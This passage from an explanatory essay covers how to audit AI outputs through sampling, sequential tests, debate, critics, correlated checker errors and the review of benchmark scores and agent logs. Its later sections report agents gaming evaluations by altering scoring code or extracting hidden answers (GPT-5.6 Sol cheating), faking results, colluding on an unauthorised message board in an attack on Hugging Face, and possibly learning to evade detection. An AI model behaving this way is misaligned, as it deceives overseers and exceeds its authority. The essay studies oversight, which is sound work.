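The agency could make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 applicants in the batch have a disqualifying fact in their files, and an audit shows that the model missed at most 500 of them. That is at most 0.5% of the batch, but it could be half of the applicants the model was supposed to flag.

### Stopping early and drawing again

A fixed sample of 300 wastes effort if the answer is clear after 200 files, and may leave the official without an answer if it isn't clear after 300. But drawing new samples until one looks good is a mistake. If 2% of the files are wrong, a sample of 149 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. An official who draws a fresh sample after each failure, up to ten samples in all, has about a 40% chance of getting one with no errors.

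*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a bias in legal document review. Some practitioners review until they think they have found most relevant documents, then check a random sample of the rest. If the sample contains anything relevant, they use it to retrain the software, continue reviewing and sample again later. The extra review finds more documents, but the process still tends to stop when a sample happens to miss the relevant documents that remain.

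Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that auditors can't use the same answers to improve a system and then to certify it. If the agency changes its summarising prompt after seeing the errors in its 300 files, it needs fresh files to test the new prompt.

A sequential test lets the official check the results repeatedly without this bias. Suppose the official wants to show that fewer than 2% of the files are wrong, and expects the true rate to be about 0.5%. They keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.015 (0.995/0.98) for each correct file and by 0.25 (0.005/0.02) for each wrong one. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 0.5% error rate divided by its probability at 2%. The official approves the batch when the score reaches 20.

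If the true rate is 2% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the official checks it. With no errors, the audit ends after 198 files. One error extends it to about 290, and each further error adds about 92. A fixed sample with no errors needs only 149 files, but a single error would make it fail.

Election officials use sequential tests in risk-limiting audits. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* defines these audits as procedures with a known minimum chance of correcting a reported outcome that is wrong. The risk limit is the largest chance of failing to correct a wrong outcome. In ballot-polling audits, officials draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count all the ballots by hand.

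For a two-candidate race with a 5% risk limit, the audit takes about 150 ballots on average if the winner really got 60% of the vote, but about 15,000 at 51%. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) calculates that a 1% sample would have confirmed the 2016 US presidential result in the vast majority of states, if the reported results were correct.

Two differences limit the comparison with the agency. Election audits protect the overall outcome, so a few misread ballots don't matter if the right candidate won, but each of the agency's applicants has their own outcome. An election audit can also end in a full count of the paper ballots, which *RiLACS* (2021) says must be trustworthy. A full check of the agency's files would take 33,000 hours, so if a sample failed, the agency would more likely reject the batch and improve the model.

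### Correcting a model's estimate with human answers

A second model could look for errors in all 100,000 recommendations, but its count might be too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that this gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

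estimate = λ × (average prediction for unchecked files) + average over checked files of (human answer − λ × prediction)

Here a human answer or prediction is 1 if the recommendation is wrong and 0 if it is right. λ controls how much weight the model's predictions get. When λ is 0, the formula uses only the human answers.

Suppose λ = 1 and the second model flags 5% of the unchecked files as wrong. Auditors check 300 random files. The model flagged 12 of these (4%), but the auditors find 9 wrong (3%), including 8 that the model flagged. On this sample, the model's rate was one percentage point too high, so the corrected estimate is 5% + (3% − 4%) = 4%. This is higher than the auditors' own 3% because their sample happened to contain a smaller share of flagged files than the rest of the batch.

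The human answers alone would give a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 1.5, roughly what the auditors would get by checking 520 files themselves. The estimate improves because the model and the auditors often agree. At this setting of λ, a model that flagged files at random would make it worse. The method also treats the auditors' answers as correct, so it can't remove an error they share with the model. And if 20 files are wrong and none is among the 300, the auditors can't tell from the sample how many the model missed.

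### Rare and catastrophic errors

A reasonable objection to auditing by sample is that it measures common errors but misses the rare ones that do the most harm. If approving one particular file would be disastrous, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. A 1% limit on the error rate also gives a clerical slip and a wrongful deportation the same weight.

Auditors deal with part of this problem by examining the most important items individually instead of sampling them. Under the PCAOB standard, they should do this for any item where they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. All six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed require or encourage auditors to select every item that alone exceeds the tolerable misstatement.

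The agency could likewise read every file in which a refusal would leave someone homeless. If there were 200, reading them would take 67 hours. The agency would have to find these files from the application forms rather than the model's summaries, which might have left out the fact that made a case serious. This method works only for dangers that someone can recognise in advance.

Repeated audits can catch faults that persist. If the same fault affects 20 files in every batch, auditing 300 files in each of twelve batches gives a 51% chance of finding it. By then it would have affected up to 240 people, so repeated audits offer little protection when even a single error is intolerable.

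Someone trying to hide errors from a random sample couldn't lower the chance of detection by choosing which files to corrupt, but could by corrupting very few. They could also keep those files out of the risky group. The objection is therefore right about the rarest errors, because reading some files can't confirm a claim about all of them. A clean sample can justify approving routine, reversible decisions if the agency holds the batch until the audit is over, but not letting a model take an irreversible action that one mistake would make catastrophic.

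### Dividing 100 hours

An agency with 100 auditor hours can check 300 files at 20 minutes each. It could sensibly use 50 hours for random checks, 30 for risk-weighted checks and 20 for files with seeded errors, not counting the time needed to prepare the seeded files.

| Check | Hours | Files | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 150 | If clean, the error rate is below about 2%, before allowing for missed errors |
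| Risk-weighted | 30 | 90 | A 25% chance of drawing one of 16 errors in the 5,000 riskiest files |
| Seeded | 20 | 60 | The auditors' catch rate, to within about 12 percentage points |

Suppose the random sample is clean and the auditors catch 39 of the 60 seeded errors, or 65%. Dividing 2% by 0.65 gives a limit of about 3%. But the true catch rate could be as low as 52%. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* handles two uncertain figures by allowing half of the 5% risk of error for each, which here raises the limit to about 4.7%. The official might have claimed a much lower limit, 1%, after 300 clean files and no seeding, but that claim would have assumed that the auditors catch every error.

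With a 65% catch rate, the auditors have about a 19% chance of catching at least one of the 20 errors if 16 are in the risky group, and about a 2% chance if none are. An agency that mainly wants to find errors should move hours from random to risk-weighted checks, while one that has to publish an error rate should move hours to random checks. Both should keep some random checks, because without them nobody would discover if the risk score were wrong.

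The agency can seed a smaller share of files over time. Four batches with 60 seeded errors each would give it 240, narrowing the margin of error on the catch rate to about six points if the auditors and the type of case stay much the same. The agency could then seed 30 files per batch and use the ten hours it saves to audit 30 more real ones. It should keep seeding some files because auditors' attention may decline as the work becomes routine.

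## Using other models to check what people cannot read

Even if the agency draws its sample carefully, nobody reads the other 99,700 files. Other models could read them all, but the official would have to trust those models as well. Researchers have tried three main ways to reduce how much trust is needed. The official could receive a summary built from smaller summaries, a list of alleged flaws to confirm, or an argument between two models.

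### Recursive summarising

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise whole novels without paying people to read every one. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined several summaries for the model to summarise again, repeating this until one summary was left. Each step made the text five to ten times shorter.

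People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just condensed, which was often a string of earlier summaries. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per summary.

The reader gets one short summary but can open the summaries beneath it, down to the original text. Suppose the agency's model condenses every 2,000 words to 200. It summarizes each of 100,000 files, then combines the summaries in five more rounds until one remains. An official who traces a statement from the final summary back to a file reads 2,000 words at each of six levels, which takes 50 minutes in total.

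Tracing can't recover a fact that the model left out of the first digest, and neither can the links in an evidence display. Each check also compares a summary only with its immediate input, as in the insurance illustration.

Wu and colleagues found that errors accumulated, and raters scored whole-book summaries lower than the individual steps. Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, which the model reported as a marriage proposal.

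Other facts matter only in combination. Small signs of resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a major theme. The agency could miss a fraud in the same way if 40 applicants named the same false landlord, because the name would not look important in any single file. Current models can read a whole novel at once, which removes some of these problems for books, but they cannot read 200 million words of case files at once.

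### Critics that point to flaws

A critic is a model that reads the source and the summary and lists the summary's flaws. A person then checks each criticism, which should be easier than finding the flaws without help.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws when they were shown up to eight criticisms from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw the writer had hidden on purpose, and people found 45% of these with the model's help and 27% without it. They don't seem to have accepted the model's criticisms blindly, because the summary's writer considered about the same share of the flaws they reported valid (71% with help and 73% without).

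Most of the model's criticisms concerned missing content. Critics have an advantage over evidence displays here, because a critic that reads the whole source can point to a page that no claim links to. But even with this help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The models were also better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. It is therefore only weak evidence that a summary is sound if a critic reports no problems.

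False alarms determine how much work a critic saves. Suppose a critic catches 80% of the agency's 2,000 wrong recommendations and also objects to 5% of the 98,000 right ones. The official gets 6,500 objections, of which 1,600 are justified. Reviewing all those files at 20 minutes each would take about 2,170 hours. If each objection cites a passage that the official can check in a minute, the work would take about 108 hours.

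More recent studies suggest that such help can work, at least when reviewers have a definite list of things to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether debt claims meet the legal requirements for a judgment when the debtor hasn't responded. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, which nearly halved the error rate. It also cut reviewing time by more than a quarter.

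The form of the help also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times as high for people given "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options, as for people given a conventional explanation. The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 28.

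Noticing a mistake doesn't always lead people to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the ratings that a panel of three AI agents gave to teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). An agency that uses a critic should therefore record what officials did about each objection, not just whether they agreed with it.

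### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed setting two models against each other. Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each model only for winning. If the source is too long for the judge to read, the models can reveal small parts of it, as long as they can't fake those parts. The judge then decides based on two opposing arguments and a few verified quotations.

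The method depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. One of Irving and colleagues' examples, about counting prime numbers, also applies to the agency's files. Suppose a model claims that exactly 12,000 of the 100,000 files contain a violation, but the true number is 12,001. Someone working alone would have to read every file to check the total.

In a debate, the model must also give a count for each half of the batch. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the opponent identifies which. The model then splits that half in two and gives new counts, and the process repeats. After at most 17 rounds, the disagreement is about a single file, which the official can open and read. Like an interactive proof, this lets a weak verifier check far more than it could by reading alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much the human has to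 inspect, which it calls "debate query complexity".

Irving and colleagues compare the gain from debate to the difference between two classes of problem in computer science. A judge with limited computing power who checks a single proposed answer can settle questions in NP, where every true answer has a short proof the judge can check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is probably much larger than NP. They treat this only as an analogy, because people aren't algorithms and real models don't play perfectly.

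"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which a program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

Later experiments used written arguments about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds with the story and could also see excerpts and an argument for each answer. The excerpts helped them choose the right answer, but the arguments didn't.

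Adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and about 72% to 73% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges could not read the story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had verified, which put them in much the same position as the agency's official. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with models as debaters.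 Judges who guessed would score about 50%.

| Experiment | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people debate, people judge | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debates, people judge | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo debates, people judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo debates, GPT-4 Turbo judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

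Michael and colleagues estimated that even someone who had read the story would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. In their debates between humans, the judges saw just 3.5% of the story on average, yet recovered much of what they were missing.

The GPT-4 debaters in that experiment quoted little new evidence and often repeated themselves. Khan and colleagues had their debaters write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive, which may explain their better result. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This is encouraging if training rewards summarisers for winning approval, because an equally skilled opponent can make persuasiveness help the judge.

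An opponent can also reveal what an adviser leaves out. In 52% of the mistaken judgements with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. But in 46% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Debate can therefore expose an omission only if the honest debater notices it.

Parrish and colleagues may have found no benefit from debate because their judges could search the story themselves and so had less to learn from the arguments. If so, debate would help an official who can't open the files more than one who can. Letting judges ask questions probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well whether or not they could ask any.

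The positive results also depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

### Debate with current models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific topics such as supersonic aircraft, with no hidden text to quote from. They collected 507 decisions from people who had stated a belief beforehand. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after a conversation with a single adviser.

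This is a real gain, but 57.6% is still close to guessing. Khan and colleagues' higher accuracy of 88% suggests that verified quotations help a great deal, though the tasks and judges also differed. Combining several people's votes and giving some more weight than others raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged debates about disputed COVID-19 claims more accurately than people did (78.5% versus 70.1%). A model that judges well on one topic may therefore do badly on another.

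Researchers have also used debate in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that models trained through debate are less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models given standard training on AI feedback. They also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method became less successful as the supervised model grew stronger.

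Debating every file would save the agency little time. Khan and colleagues limited debates to 900 words, nearly half the length of a case file, so reading 100,000 debates would take 6,250 hours. If two models first judged every file and debated only the 3,000 on which they disagreed, the official could read those debates in about 190 hours. But the models would not debate a file that they both got wrong in the same way.

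### Obfuscated arguments

In the counting example, the opponent can always find the wrong half because it has read the files. But some false arguments have flaws that no opponent can find. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in December 2020. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many smaller ones. At least one of these is false, but neither debater can work out which.

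*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a number is the product of two different 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but an ordinary computer has no practical way to find its factors. A debater who claims it is prime could divide the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges and claim that none contains a factor.

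The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but has a one-in-a-million chance of picking it. The judge sees a debater who objects to an argument but cannot say what is wrong with it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already addressed a related weakness in the original theory of debate, which could require an honest debater to do an impossibly large amount of computation. Its protocols let the honest debater win with a feasible amount, even if the dishonest one does far more.

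Prover-estimator debate goes further by not requiring the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

Suppose the prover makes 100 smaller claims, one of them false, and all 100 must be true for the main claim to hold. The estimator can't find the false one, so it gives each a probability of 99%. The prover can't exploit this, because it can't identify the badly wrong estimate either. If the estimates were independent, the main claim would have only a 37% chance of being true (0.99^100), so the prover would fail to establish it.

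An honest argument with 100 necessary steps could get the same 37%, since an error of one percentage point in each estimate is hard to expose. The guarantee therefore assumes that the honest side has a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. It also assumes that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's and that the human judges the final, smallest claims correctly. It isn't clear how many practical arguments are stable. Most disputes about the agency's files end at a page someone can open, so obfuscation is a greater danger in long scientific or legal arguments.

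### Shared blind spots

A second model helps much less if it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the agency's 2,000 wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, which leaves 80. If they always miss the same cases, 400 remain, as many as with one checker.

Partial overlap falls between these extremes. If two checkers each miss a share m of the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, they both miss a share of m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

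| Correlation between misses | Share both miss | Errors left out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 205 |
| 1 | 20% | 400 |

The middle row uses the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured between the errors of nine language models. The models were classifying how pairs of texts relate, so the correlation could be quite different for case files. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

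The paper's title comes from a standard formula for how many independent votes n correlated votes are worth, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). For nine models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.391, this is about 2.2. Extra votes from small models also add little accuracy. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five raised one small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

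Better models may still miss each other's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, so using a second checker from another company may not help. A different kind of model may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically to make decisions.

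Shared errors can also make a search look more complete than it was. The official could estimate how many errors remain by comparing what two checkers found, as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Each checker finds 1,600 errors, and at a correlation of 0.39 they have 1,405 in common. The second checker has found 88% of the errors the first one found, so the official might assume that it finds 88% of all errors, which gives a total of about 1,822. Together the checkers found 1,795, so the official would think that about 27 remained, when the true number is 205.

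Two checkers sometimes miss the same problem because of what they read, not how they reason. If both see only a digest that omits the disqualifying fact, neither can find it, however different the models are. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge model flagged a bad answer only after it saw the three source passages. The agency should therefore give every checker the full file.

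Combining models can still catch more errors than using one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) seeded 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it isn't clear how much extra work the combined list would give a reviewer.

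The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. The systems had no original to compare with the altered paper. The agency's checkers can compare a digest with its file, so they should spot omissions more easily. The agency can test this by deleting a decisive fact from each of 60 digests. If two checkers each missed 20% of the deletions, they would both miss about two if their misses were independent, and 12 if they missed the same ones.

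## Test scores and agent logs as summaries

An agency that wants a model to read its files or check another model's work will probably compare benchmark scores first. These scores are also summaries, drawn from the traces of every attempt at every task. The people who use the scores to buy a model or approve its release rarely read the traces.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking challenges. Its paper *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that this produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. If every model made the same number of attempts, each model's pass rate condensed 710 transcripts into one number.

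The transcripts showed that some failures had little to do with ability. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. If an agent passes 45% of its attempts, refuses 10% and fails the rest, its pass rate is 45% overall and 50% with refusals excluded. The overall rate is the one needed by someone who plans to use the agent as it is, while the 50% rate is for someone who wants to know what it could do if its refusals were removed.

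### What a pass or a fail leaves out

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where agents' logs contradicted their scores. Some agents passed by finding the answers in online blogs or by altering the evaluation code to report success. Others failed because a tool was missing or the scoring had a bug. All failures also get the same score, whether the agent made a small syntax error or deleted part of the project.

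They then closely examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and another model plays the customer. Model judges read the logs of 13 agents to find tasks where the grading seemed wrong, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy given to the agent. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

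The score was the share of tasks an agent would complete on all five attempts. Leaving out the 25 faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, the agents reliably completed about 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and about ten of those were among the 25 sound ones, so almost all the faulty tasks counted as failures.

A corrected score can still hide differences that matter to a buyer. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

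### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
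|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

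Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly, while counting the run as a success may overstate it. Leaving the run out avoids assuming either result, but the remaining runs may not be typical, since cheating helps a model most on the tasks that are hardest for it. Excluding such runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

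The rule for counting cheating can decide the result. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in four, failing honestly in four and cheating in 12. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if those runs are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so it could be shorter than, longer than or equal to the length of these tasks, depending on the rule.

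Nobody could work out the rule from the score, because a model that never cheated and failed 16 of the 20 attempts would also score 20%. The choice of rule changes what a reader would conclude about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

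Stating the rule helps, but undetected cheating counts as a success under all three rules. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, which should have made cheating easier to spot. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a future model seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. A low count of cheating runs is therefore ambiguous, like an empty box in an evidence display.

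METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible way to handle a failed measurement, but it means the conclusion depended on other summaries.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts on each.

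By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

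They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests accepted only code containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior the description didn't specify. One problem's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three. The other seven had various faults.

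The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to all 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions makes failure more likely. The audited group should contain far more of these faults than the rest, just as the agency's odd-looking files contained more errors than its normal-looking ones.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, but the audit didn't cover 362 others, so the true share could be anywhere from 16.4%, if none of those is faulty, to 88.8%, if all are. The lower end is much more plausible for tests that reject correct solutions, because a model could hardly keep passing them unless it had seen the expected answer. But the audit couldn't measure how many tests accept wrong code, since a model would tend to pass those problems. Checking a random sample of the 362 would help estimate how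 common both faults are. If engineers checked 50 and found no faults, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the faulty share of the 362 at about 6%, or roughly 21 more problems.

If no model could fairly pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best score of 80.9% would be close to that maximum. A higher score might reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its reasoning. The task was scored as an ordinary pass, and only the reasoning trace showed where the answer might have come from.

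OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which suggests they had seen this material in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, though it found some signs of the same problem there.

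The 138 problems each received at least six reviews, or at least 828 in total, and made up little more than a quarter of the benchmark. Few people who quote a score could do this work themselves.

### Reviewing the logs of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks began communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why.

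For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person about 52 hours to read. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take about 34 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI.

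| Material | What models did | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts | Searched all of them twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour | Selected passages, mostly ones that models had picked out |
| About 1.2 million message-board entries | Wrote rules to sort them, and picked out important messages | "Many" messages |
| Well over 1,000 pages of analysis | Wrote it | Part of it |

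The report doesn't give the number of messages people read or the share of the transcripts they saw. They read some passages chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out, and they questioned nine of those researchers. They didn't have time to read or use much of the analysis from two of the twelve searches, the ones on joint projects and team structures.

The public therefore saw findings that had passed through several summaries. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up parts of the transcripts, and wrote an account of its findings. People then used these accounts to write the report. If GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked an event, another search or a random passage could still reveal it.

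### How the investigators chose the transcripts

At first, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an agent look for the transcript that each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the source transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced about 25%.

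The investigators had therefore been studying a minority of the relevant activity. They could not have learned this from the 285 transcripts, because each one looked complete enough by itself. They learned it by sampling from a different record. Similarly, the agency should draw its audit sample from its own register of applications instead of the model's list.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple text search for the message board's address. The investigators already had some of them. They drew another 100 messages, and this time an agent traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. It linked another six to an agent in the collection but couldn't find the author of the last one.

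Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Their sample had one unexplained message in 100, which puts the missing share below about 5% and supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%". They estimate that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps. Both figures depend on the model that did the tracing.

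### Limits of the investigation

The main limitation, which the investigators acknowledge, is that they often had to trust the models' accounts. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues think GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable.

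GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have reduced this danger, though different models also share blind spots.

The records were not entirely reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked experimental results. The investigators found small, obvious cases, but they can't rule out more convincing fakes that nobody detected.

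OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions for the investigation. The questions didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without the models. The result is much better than no review, and the broad account is better supported than the motives or anecdotes that people couldn't check.

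### Tools for searching traces

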